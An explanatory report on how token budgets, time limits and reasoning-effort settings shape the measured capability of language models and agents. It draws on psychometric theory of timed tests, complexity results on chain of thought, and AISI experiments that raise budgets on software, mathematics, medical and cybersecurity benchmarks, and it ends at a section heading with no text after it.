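# How time limits, token budgets and reasoning effort affect the measured capability of AI systems

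## What it means for an AI system to be short of time

People who test an AI system decide how much text it may produce, how many minutes an attempt may last and how much it should reason before it answers, and these choices affect its score. Text is measured in tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an exercise that simulates an attack on a company's network and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested could complete the exercise on a budget below 30 million tokens.

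A limit of 30 million tokens is only loosely a time limit. How it relates to hours and minutes depends on how a language model works.

### How a language model spends time

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. The amount of computation in a pass hardly depends on how difficult the question is. EleutherAI's *Transformer math*, a technical guide to the computation these models require, estimates about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (a number adjusted during training). A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters therefore does about 200 billion operations per token. This figure is approximate because longer texts require more computation.

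A model cannot spend extra computation on a token because it is hard. It can compute more only by writing more, because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes one pass through a model with L layers as a circuit of depth L, which means that the number of operations that must follow one another stays the same however long the input is. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and then takes it as input.

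Some problems need that depth because each step depends on the result of the one before, as when you square a number repeatedly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied such tasks on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Without intermediate steps, a transformer of constant depth and finite precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which covers what circuits of constant depth and moderate size can compute. When the model wrote out its steps first (a chain of thought), accuracy rose sharply, most of all for models with few layers. Extra tokens help only if they contain intermediate work. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that replacing the chain with filler tokens lowers accuracy to the best a shallow circuit can reach.

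A model can also work longer by taking more steps. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. The software around it, called the harness, provides the tools, manages the text the model reads and enforces the limits. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one model call together with any tool calls the model makes in response. The harness adds the results to the text, and the next step starts from there. In its record of about 4,300 sessions by 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, a request took an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls.

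Finally, the model can start over and make another attempt. Writing more, taking more steps and making more attempts all use inference compute, which is the computation a model does while working on a task rather than during training.

### Four quantities that "time" can mean

A model that writes 80 tokens a second writes 80 × 3,600 = 288,000 output tokens in an hour. For a single question with a single answer, a time limit is therefore mostly a limit on output tokens. These usually include reasoning tokens, the working that a model writes before its reply. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model uses reasoning tokens to break down the prompt and consider several approaches.

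An agent's total token count can be many times the length of the record of its work, because the model re-reads the earlier text at every step. If the record starts empty and each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads 1,000 tokens at step one, 2,000 at step two, and 1,000 × n(n+1)/2 tokens in total after n steps. That is about 5 million tokens after 100 steps and 20 million after 200, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Harnesses slow this growth by compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary once the record becomes too long.

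In the trace that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median step re-read about 119,000 tokens of history, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Overall, the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, or about 294 read for each one written. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check the repair. The average task used 3,500 times as many tokens as a code-reasoning problem answered in one round. Total tokens differed by up to thirtyfold between runs on the same task, so a fixed budget can cut off one run of a model without affecting another.

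A token budget, the largest number of tokens a model may use on one attempt, is ambiguous until the tester states which tokens count. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens together. A budget of the same size that counted only output tokens would be far more generous.

Wall-clock time is the real time that passes, including the time the model spends waiting for a tool or a server. In the trace, tools took 59.8% of the time between a request and its answer. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the tool time. The cost in money also depends on the type of token, because providers charge different prices for each. They store text that the model has already processed and charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price to re-read it, while output costs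 several times more than fresh input.

The table below converts one hour of writing at 80 tokens a second into all four quantities, using averages from the trace that Zhu and colleagues published.

| Quantity | Amount | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 288,000 | 80 tokens a second for 3,600 seconds |
| Total tokens | about 85 million | 294 tokens read for each token written |
| Wall-clock time | about 3.6 hours | one hour of writing plus 2.6 hours of tool use |
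| Money | about $70 | list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 |

The last line consists of 81 million re-read tokens at $0.50 per million, 3.6 million new input tokens at $6.25 per million and the output at $25 per million. Output accounts for about a tenth of the bill. At the same ratio, a budget of 30 million total tokens would allow only about 100,000 output tokens, or 21 minutes of writing at 80 tokens a second. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They come from everyday programming, where sessions stay open and text accumulates. A benchmark task starts with almost no prior text, so its ratio of input to output is likely to be lower.

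There is no fixed conversion rate between the four. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate one because some benchmarks limit minutes or steps and others limit tokens. For each of their own runs, they counted the tokens used by the time the published limit would have stopped it. They averaged these counts for each model, then took the median across models. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with limits between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, the result was roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens. A faster server or a wordier model would have changed these figures.

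Money does not convert reliably into tokens or finished work either. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. It also reviews a comparison in which the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses that ran the same model. Some limits are still set in money. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a dollar cap on a single agent session, which pauses when it reaches the cap.

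### Four ways of being rushed

The simplest limit cuts off generation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lets users set a maximum number of output tokens per response, and Anthropic's *Effort* describes this maximum as a hard limit on reasoning and reply combined. A model that uses all these tokens on reasoning gives no answer. A harness can also cut off a whole run by stopping the agent when its total budget runs out. The tester must then decide whether to count the unfinished attempt as a failure, a question that measurement theory has treated formally.

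Reasoning effort is a setting that makes a model write more or less intermediate reasoning before it answers. Claude models offer up to five levels, from low to max, and Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a lower level, the model reasons less on the same problem and makes fewer and terser tool calls, but nothing interrupts it. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that effort governs how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before it checks in with the user. A low-effort run can therefore end early with a finished but poorly checked answer, without hitting a limit that would appear in the records. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, while earlier Opus models run at high, so a tester who leaves the setting alone compares them at different levels.

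A third kind of rush occurs when a wall-clock limit expires while tools or servers are slow. Engineers call this a timeout, and it can happen even if the model has made no mistake. Half of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 allow about 15 minutes or less. In 15 minutes, a model that writes 80 tokens a second can produce at most 72,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues observed a median of 33.9 tokens a second for Codex, including the wait for the first token, and at that rate the total is about 30,500. If the agent also has to spend ten of those minutes compiling a program, either total falls by two thirds.

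A model can also be given a stated deadline, which is a limit it is told about. The deadline can change the model's behaviour even if the model never reaches it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a version for agents, in which the model receives a running countdown of the tokens left for the whole task and uses it to set priorities and finish in an orderly way. The budget is advisory, so its effect depends on how the model responds to the countdown. A model that responds badly could skip work it had more than enough tokens to do.

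Several of these limits usually apply at once. McFadyen and colleagues ran their models at high effort and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens and 90 minutes per call. In tasks with tools, they also limited each tool call to 180 seconds. Each attempt in their main experiment had a total budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. They re-ran every attempt that hit the 90-minute limit. If they had kept those attempts, slow servers would have counted against the models.

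A provider can shorten the wait for a model's answer by serving the model faster or by lowering its reasoning effort, which saves time by removing some of the work. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* examines how much speed a provider can gain by charging a higher price per token. Anthropic sells a faster service called *Fast mode*, which the company says produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with no change in capability. At 200 tokens a second, a model can write 720,000 tokens in an hour, compared with 288,000 at 80 tokens a second. Faster service therefore lets the same model do more work under a wall-clock limit, but under a token budget it only shortens the wait.

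### Capability and measured performance

Measured performance is how well a system did in a particular test under that test's limits, whereas capability is what it can do when the limits don't hold it back. Testers can't observe capability directly, but they can plot the score at increasing budgets to get a capability curve, then look for a plateau, where more budget adds almost nothing. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on capability.

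Even a plateau in performance is specific to the set-up. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on steps or a timeout can flatten a curve by itself, and that a different harness might raise it again. One can also fairly object to treating the high end of the curve as the real capability, because a user who will pay for one minute of work gains little from knowing what the model does in ten hours. McFadyen and colleagues accept that both ends matter, since the high end indicates what a well-funded actor could achieve and the low end indicates what people with few resources could. A claim about capability should therefore state the resources it assumes.

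An evaluation should specify how the model may use its budget, as well as the budget's size. The same budget can cover one long attempt, in which the agent explores and repairs its mistakes (serial work), or several shorter attempts, from which the tester takes a success or a combined answer (parallel work). Suppose a short attempt succeeds one time in five. Ten independent attempts then produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, although someone still has to recognise the correct one. But if the task needs 5 million tokens of connected work, ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail. Ten one-hour attempts run in parallel finish in the same hour as a single attempt, but they use ten times the tokens and cost ten times as much.

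A test score depends on the model, its time or token budget, and how it uses that budget. The question is when limits make a model look less capable than it is, when they make no difference, and when a short limit makes a model look better in comparison with people, who write far more slowly.

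## What measurement theory says about timed tests

For about a century, psychologists have studied how time limits affect people's test scores. They distinguish tests that measure how fast someone works from tests that measure how hard a problem someone can solve. The same distinction applies to language models.

### Speed tests and power tests

The psychometrician Harold Gulliksen gave the classical definitions of speed tests and power tests in 1950. A speed test consists of questions so easy that everyone could answer them all correctly, with a time limit so short that nobody finishes. The score is the number of questions completed. A power test has a fixed set of questions of increasing difficulty and no time limit, so the score depends only on which questions a person can solve.

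Most real tests mix speed and power in unknown proportions. An exam with a time limit still works as a power test if nearly everyone finishes, so testers check how many people leave the last questions blank. This check misses anyone who reached the end by rushing.

People who work faster make more mistakes. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (2016), a review from the Educational Testing Service, discusses this speed–accuracy trade-off and how testers have tried to deal with it. Suppose one person answers 20 of 30 questions and gets 19 right, while another answers all 30 and gets 21 right. The second person has the higher score, but got only 70% of their answers right, compared with 95% for the first. The two scores alone don't show who would do better with another half hour.

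Whether a time limit is a flaw depends on the test's construct, the ability it is meant to measure. Bridgeman, McBride and Monaghan (2004) give typing as a case where a time limit is essential, because speed is part of the skill. They add that testers also set limits to save money, for example on supervisors' fees, and that too tight a limit threatens a test's validity if speed is not part of the construct. In *Time limits and speed of working in assessments*, a report for England's exam regulator Ofqual, Holmes (2025) says that tests that aren't meant to measure speed should allow enough time for all or nearly all test takers. Otherwise, some of the differences between scores reflect speed, and psychometricians call this construct-irrelevant variance.

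Testers can measure the effect of a time limit by giving the same test with and without one. The testing standards of the American Educational Research Association call for such research, but Hanson, Carvalho and Stewart report in *Don’t rush me! How Time Limits Affect Candidates’ Testing Experience and Scores* that the literature contains almost none. They compared timed and untimed versions of the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. The average score was −0.35 with the limit and −0.41 without it, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The difference was not statistically significant. All three authors worked for Pearson, which publishes the test.

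Other time limits do lower people's scores. Researchers gave extra time to 122 military trainees on a practice version of the Canadian Forces Aptitude Test. Trainees with and without a learning disability both scored higher and attempted more questions, and an experiment with 234 university students gave similar results. The test's validity appeared to be about the same with and without the extra time. A test can therefore remain useful for selecting applicants even if its time limit lowers their scores. But someone who wants to know whether an AI system can do a particular dangerous task needs to know how high it can score, not how it ranks against other systems.

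A time limit may also affect some kinds of question more than others. *Time Limited Testing Taxes Working Memory*, a conference poster by Poling and Carpenter (2018), found that time limits affected questions that rely on working memory differently from questions that rely on insight. If that holds generally, no single correction can convert a timed score into an untimed one.

Holmes's criterion also applies to AI systems. If a benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can repair software, and speed is not part of the construct, nearly all attempts should end before reaching the limit. The tester therefore has to count the attempts that reach it.

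### Correct, wrong or unfinished

A question left blank because time ran out provides different information from a wrong answer. Schweizer, Reiß and Troche (2019), in *Does the Effect of a Time Limit for Testing Impair Structural Investigations*, used simulations to examine whether a statistical model of a test should represent the source of such omissions separately. For language models, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, separate unfinished attempts from wrong answers with a method from medical statistics. In a study of patients who may die of either of two diseases, some are still alive when the study ends. The researchers know how long those patients survived but not what they will die of. Similarly, when an attempt hits a token limit, nobody knows whether its answer would have been right.

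At a budget of B output tokens, an attempt has one of three outcomes:

- F₁(B) is the probability that it has finished with a correct answer.
- F₂(B) is the probability that it has finished with a wrong answer.
- S(B) is the probability that it is still unfinished.

With budget B, an attempt finishes correctly with probability F₁(B), finishes incorrectly with probability F₂(B), or remains unfinished with probability S(B), so F₁(B) + F₂(B) + S(B) = 1. If the tester counts unfinished attempts as failures, the expected score is F₁(B). Accuracy among finished attempts is F₁(B) / (F₁(B) + F₂(B)). The expected score is this accuracy multiplied by the chance of finishing, 1 − S(B), so a low score can come from low accuracy, a low chance of finishing, or both.

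Jiang and colleagues tested ten versions of the open models Qwen and Gemma on 2,787 competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection. Each model attempted each problem ten times, with its thinking mode off and a cap of 4,096 output tokens. Of the 278,700 attempts, 3.4% hit the cap.

One problem was to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one attempt, Qwen3 8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it hit the cap. With a cap of 2,000 tokens, the score for these three attempts would have been one in three, and the accuracy among finished attempts would have been 100%. With the actual cap, the score is still one in three, but the accuracy among finished attempts is 50%. Accuracy among finished attempts is hard to compare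 across budgets because each budget selects a different set of attempts.

The shares of correct, wrong and unfinished attempts also limit what the score could have been without the cap. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 40 are correct, 10 are wrong and 50 are unfinished. The score is 40%, and accuracy among finished attempts is 40/50, or 80%. Removing the cap would not change the results of the finished attempts. If all 50 unfinished attempts failed, the score would stay at 40%, and if they all succeeded, it would be 90%. In general, the uncapped score lies between F₁(B) and F₁(B) + S(B).

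The table shows this calculation for four of the models, using the counts that Jiang and colleagues report for 1,387 of the problems. Each row covers 13,870 attempts.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished | Range for the uncapped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% | 74.2–74.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 88.2% | 87.3–88.3% |
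| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% | 88.2–97.9% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 97.3–97.6% |

Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B have almost the same score, but a higher token cap could raise Qwen3 14B's score by one point at most and Qwen3.5 9B's by almost ten. When Qwen3.5 9B finishes an attempt, it is about as accurate as Gemma4 31B. It scores nine points lower overall because it writes about twice as much (an average of 1,229 tokens per attempt, compared with 595) and hits the cap more often.

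These ranges depend on the assumption that the limit did not change how the model worked before reaching it. Jiang and colleagues make the same assumption when they use their recorded attempts to estimate results at smaller caps. The assumption is reasonable for a cap that the model doesn't know about. It fails for a stated deadline, because models that are told about a limit can change how they work. It also fails if the tester lowers the reasoning effort to save time, because the calculation then treats wrong answers as permanent even if the model would have corrected them at high effort. In the example, the true upper limit could then be above 90%.

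Narrowing the range takes further assumptions. Assuming that unfinished attempts would succeed as often as finished ones gives 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 80 correct answers out of 100. The MATH results suggest that this is often too optimistic. For all ten models, the rate at which unfinished attempts reached a correct answer rose early and then fell. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4 31B, the rate of wrong answers eventually exceeded the rate of correct ones, so attempts that ended late were more often wrong than right. A likely reason is that harder problems take longer. No attempt ran beyond 4,096 tokens, so these results don't show whether the attempts that were cut off would have succeeded.

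Differences between problems also affect the results of repeated attempts. Jiang and colleagues predicted the success rate p for each problem at a budget of 512 tokens, then used 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ to calculate the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The calculated chance averaged 90%, but the observed figure was 51%. They attribute the gap to errors in the predictions and to differences between problems that the predictions missed. If a model almost never finishes a certain problem within 512 tokens, ten attempts at it will usually all fail.

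### Why some tasks need a minimum number of tokens

On some tasks, a tight cap makes success impossible rather than just less likely, because the model can't write all the intermediate steps that serial work requires. Computer scientists have worked out how much these steps add to what a model can compute.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measure the number of intermediate steps relative to the length of the input. A transformer that answers without intermediate steps can't simulate every finite automaton (a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves among a fixed set of states). It also can't always tell whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Both results rest on widely believed but unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

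A logarithmic number of steps, about 20 for an input of a million tokens, adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it would help. With a number of steps proportional to the input length n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, and with a number proportional to n² it can solve the path problem. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues prove a related result for transformers with less numerical precision.

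These theorems show what some transformer could do with enough steps. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study the minimum number of steps needed. They use a simplified transformer in which only a limited amount of information about the earlier text can influence each new token. In this model, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding three numbers that sum to zero in modular arithmetic, and the path problem. The proof constructs pairs of inputs that have different answers but look identical to the model at every step of a short chain, so the model gives both the same answer and gets one wrong.

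Tomlinson and colleagues also tested commercial models on these tasks. GPT-5.2's use of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with input size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Performance fell substantially when the researchers set the reasoning budget too low.

Suppose a model needs two reasoning tokens for each item in a list and is capped at 16,000 reasoning tokens. It can process at most 8,000 items, so it fails every time on a list of 10,000, even though it applies the right procedure without error.

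*Ceiling of a Task* examines how useful an incomplete chain of thought is. The researchers trained small transformers to multiply a sequence of n elements of a mathematical group, where each product depends on the one before. Of the models trained to write a chain of fixed length, only those with n steps solved the task. In open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, erasing the reasoning before the model answered lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME by 52 to 82 percentage points. When the researchers kept only the first part of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. A model that has to stop halfway may therefore gain little from the tokens it has used.

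The theory establishes that a failure can result from the token budget alone, but it doesn't establish how many tokens a given benchmark requires. Its results describe how the requirement grows with the size of the input, and they depend on how the researchers idealise a transformer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) bounds the length of the chain needed for several tasks, including parity (deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones). But in the model that Tomlinson and colleagues use, parity needs no chain. An agent can also use far fewer tokens by writing a short program to do the sequential work instead of doing it in text.

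### Does failure under a tight limit show a lack of competence?

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how a person or system does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates this with infants. Babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, which can make them seem not to know that objects fall. But when psychologists show them an object that appears to float without support, they stare at it for longer, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

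The same reasoning gives an argument about AI systems under tight limits:

1. A system has a competence if it can meet the standard of success on a task under ideal conditions.
2. A tight limit can stop a system that has the competence from meeting that standard.
3. A system without the competence would also fail under that limit.
4. An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second.
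5. Failure under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence that the competence is missing.

The definition of competence comes from Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They chose it because the usual definition refers to knowledge, a word some people would apply only to humans. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing competence, which ignores other causes, such as limits on computation.

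One of their examples is an experimental model that reasons by repeating an internal calculation instead of writing text. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions its top answer was "jars", which is wrong, and after more it was "glow sticks". The model and the question stayed the same, so only the amount of computation can explain the change. Together with the theory of serial computation, this supports the claim that a limit can make a competent system fail.

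Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks a competence if a competent model would probably have failed too. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a competence, and that a model without it always fails. If a competent model would fail 95% of the time under a tight limit, one failure reduces the probability that the model is competent from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49%. If a competent model would fail only 10% of the time under a generous limit, one failure reduces the probability from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%.

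The argument doesn't show that the model has the competence. Success can mislead too, as when a student cheats, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single test neither establishes a capacity nor rules it out. The argument also doesn't show that every failure is due to the limit. Firestone describes a project that taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, because a chimpanzee's vocal tract might be what prevents it from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made a real lack of competence more likely. The equivalent for a model is to raise the limit and test again. Where a model finished well within the limit and was wrong, as Qwen3 14B was in 11.7% of its attempts at the MATH problems, a higher limit would not have changed the result.

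### Two objections

Some people will object that speed and cost are part of ability. A translator who takes a week over a page is worse than one who produces an identical translation in an hour. On this view, a model that needs ten times as many tokens to solve a problem is less capable, and a test with a generous limit hides the difference.

The objection is right about many tests. If the construct is the ability to repair a fault within 15 minutes, a model's failure to do so is direct evidence that it lacks that ability, and the argument above doesn't apply. The failure still doesn't show that the model can't repair the fault with more time. The tester has to decide whether the test measures the ability to repair the fault at all or to repair it within the limit, just as a human examiner has to decide whether an exam measures typing or essay writing.

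Speed should also be kept separate from ability for models because a provider can serve the same model faster. The number of tokens a model needs under a given set-up is more plausibly part of its ability. By that measure, Gemma4 31B is better than Qwen3.5 9B on the MATH problems, since it reaches the same accuracy among finished attempts with half the text. Reporting the score at several token budgets captures this advantage without treating Qwen3.5 9B as unable to solve the problems.

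Anyone who considers a time limit part of the ability being tested should apply that view to people as well as models, which matters when setting the rules for comparing them. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a tendency to dismiss human errors as slips while counting every error against a model.

Another objection is that "capability with an unlimited budget" has no definite value. Competence is defined under ideal conditions, which for a model seem to include as much computation as it can use. But with enough computation, even weak methods succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. After 5,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With no limit on attempts, every model with any chance of success would eventually solve the problem, and the differences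 between those models would disappear. The same difficulty arises in theory, where Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers can solve every problem in P if they may write polynomially many steps, though they add that running a large model for that long is probably impractical.

The uncapped score does have a definite value once the tester fixes the model, the prompt, the harness and the number of attempts. If the cap doesn't affect how the model works, F₁(B) can't fall as B grows, because an attempt that has finished correctly stays correct. F₁(B) also can't exceed 1, so it approaches a fixed value, even if nobody can run the model long enough to measure it. In the example of 100 attempts, this value lies between 40% and 90%. The value can change if the tester allows a different harness or more attempts, so the objection still applies to any claim about capability that doesn't specify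 these.

Millière and Rathkopf also tie competence to how general and flexible a system's computations are. They would not say a system was competent at addition if it only looked up sums in a table of memorised answers. A similar point applies to a model that guesses thousands of times until a checking program accepts an answer. The model and the checker together can solve the problem, which may be all that matters to someone worried about misuse, but that is a different ability from solving it in one connected attempt.

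The argument about competence doesn't require an unlimited budget. If a model fails with 1 million tokens and reliably succeeds with 10 million under the same set-up, the smaller budget caused the failure, whatever the model would do with a billion. If the model fails a task even at the largest budget anyone has tried, the argument gives no reason to think that it has a hidden competence. Attempts that ended in wrong answers are evidence against it, and attempts that hit the limit are inconclusive.

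## Experiments that vary the token budget

When an attempt ends at the token limit, a tester can find out what the model would have done with more tokens only by raising the limit and running the task again. AISI published three studies that did this, in March, June and July 2026. The June study, by McFadyen and colleagues, covers the widest range of tasks and varies the test rules as well as the token budget.

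### The June 2026 study

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro test software work. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model has to change a real code base so that it passes a set of tests. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems. HealthBench scores replies in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. Humanity's Last Exam asks expert questions from many academic fields. McFadyen and colleagues removed its multiple-choice questions because a model with many tries could guess the answers.

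They also reused AISI data from two cybersecurity benchmarks. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to obtain a hidden piece of text from a test system. The other is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company's network. Ten models attempted the capture-the-flag tasks and five attempted The Last Ones, which brings the total to 12 different models.

The token caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million, ten to a thousand times the usual caps. Two other changes helped the models use such large budgets. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could also submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt, each time refining its last answer or trying a different approach.

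Each model attempted each task five times without feedback and five times with it. Without feedback, the model received the same message after every answer, confirming only that the harness had saved it. With feedback, the model was told whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, another language model compared the latest answers and stopped the attempt if three or more in a row meant the same thing. The cybersecurity data come only from tests with feedback.

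### The cumulative curve and its plateau

McFadyen and colleagues recorded the number of tokens at which each attempt first reached its best score. Suppose a model's second answer is correct and is submitted after 1.2 million tokens. The attempt scores 0 at every budget below 1.2 million tokens and 1 at every larger budget. The capability curve is the average of these scores over all attempts at each budget, so one long run gives a score for every smaller budget.

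This shortcut, like Jiang and colleagues' estimates for smaller caps, assumes that the budget doesn't change how the model works. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, warns that this assumption fails if the agent's behaviour depends on what it expects to happen later.

The curve also can't fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier correct one. It therefore wouldn't show any harm from extra tokens. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found such harm in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, where longer reasoning made models less accurate on tasks constructed for the study.

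To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Here y(cap) is the score at the largest budget tested and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from a doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 60.6% at 10 million, g is 0.6 / 0.301, or about 2 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat g below 1 as a plateau, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

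| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 10 million | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million | mixed, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 5 million | one of six without feedback |
| HealthBench | 100 | 10 million | none of six |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | 50 million | all ten |
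| The Last Ones | 1 | 100 million | three of five |

Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, probably did so because it got stuck, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, probably because it had already completed most of the 32 steps.

The threshold of 1 point for g is a convention, and on small benchmarks a single successful attempt can cross it. FrontierMath has 12 tasks, so the curve for one model under one condition is based on 60 attempts. One success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score and makes g about 5.5. SWE-Bench Pro has 500 attempts per curve, so crossing the threshold takes two successes in the second half.

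A plateau can also occur because the models stop before using all their tokens. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended because the model kept repeating its answer, including all attempts on HealthBench. The cap of 10 million tokens therefore had almost no effect on these benchmarks, and the flat curve shows that the models ran out of different answers under this set-up. On Terminal-Bench, 34.5% of the attempts without feedback used their whole budget.

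### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The next table shows how much scores rose between the budget that published evaluations typically allow and the cap in this study. Where published budgets vary, McFadyen and colleagues started from the largest. Gains are averaged across the six models and given in percentage points (or HealthBench's own points), with the spread after ±. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, to make the benchmarks easier to compare.

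| Benchmark | Budgets compared | Gain, both conditions | Gain without feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 8.3 ± 7.5 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.4 ± 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 1.0 |
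| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.1 |

Scores at the usual token budgets understate what models can do by a good deal on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and by almost nothing on HealthBench. The spreads on the first two are nearly as large as the gains, so some models gained far more than others. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath also rests on few problems, since it amounts to about 14 extra successes in a model's 120 attempts. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

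Terminal-Bench scores rose by only 1.3 points when the budget went from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, but the gain is small because the budget grew by only 37%. If the score kept rising at the same rate with the logarithm of the budget, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, which is close to the figure for FrontierMath. Nobody has shown that the rate would hold that far, but it is consistent with the finding that all six models were still improving at the cap.

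The way the attempts ended also suggests that a higher token cap could raise the score on Terminal-Bench but could hardly change it on SWE-Bench Pro, if repetitive attempts still count as failures. On Terminal-Bench with feedback, 65.8% of attempts ended with a correct answer, 21.0% ended in repetition and 13.2% ran out of tokens, so the score without a cap would lie between 65.8% and 79.0%. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, only 0.3% of attempts ran out of tokens, so the range is 68.7% to 69.0%.

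AISI reported in July that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the same two software benchmarks. The June table shows gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points because it starts from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, by which point the models had already solved most of the tasks they were going to solve. Those starting budgets are at the top of the range that published evaluations allow on these benchmarks, while 1 million is near the bottom. AISI doesn't say whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. Either way, evaluations with tight budgets substantially understate what models can do on software tasks, while those with the most generous published budgets understate it only slightly.

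### More time or more help?

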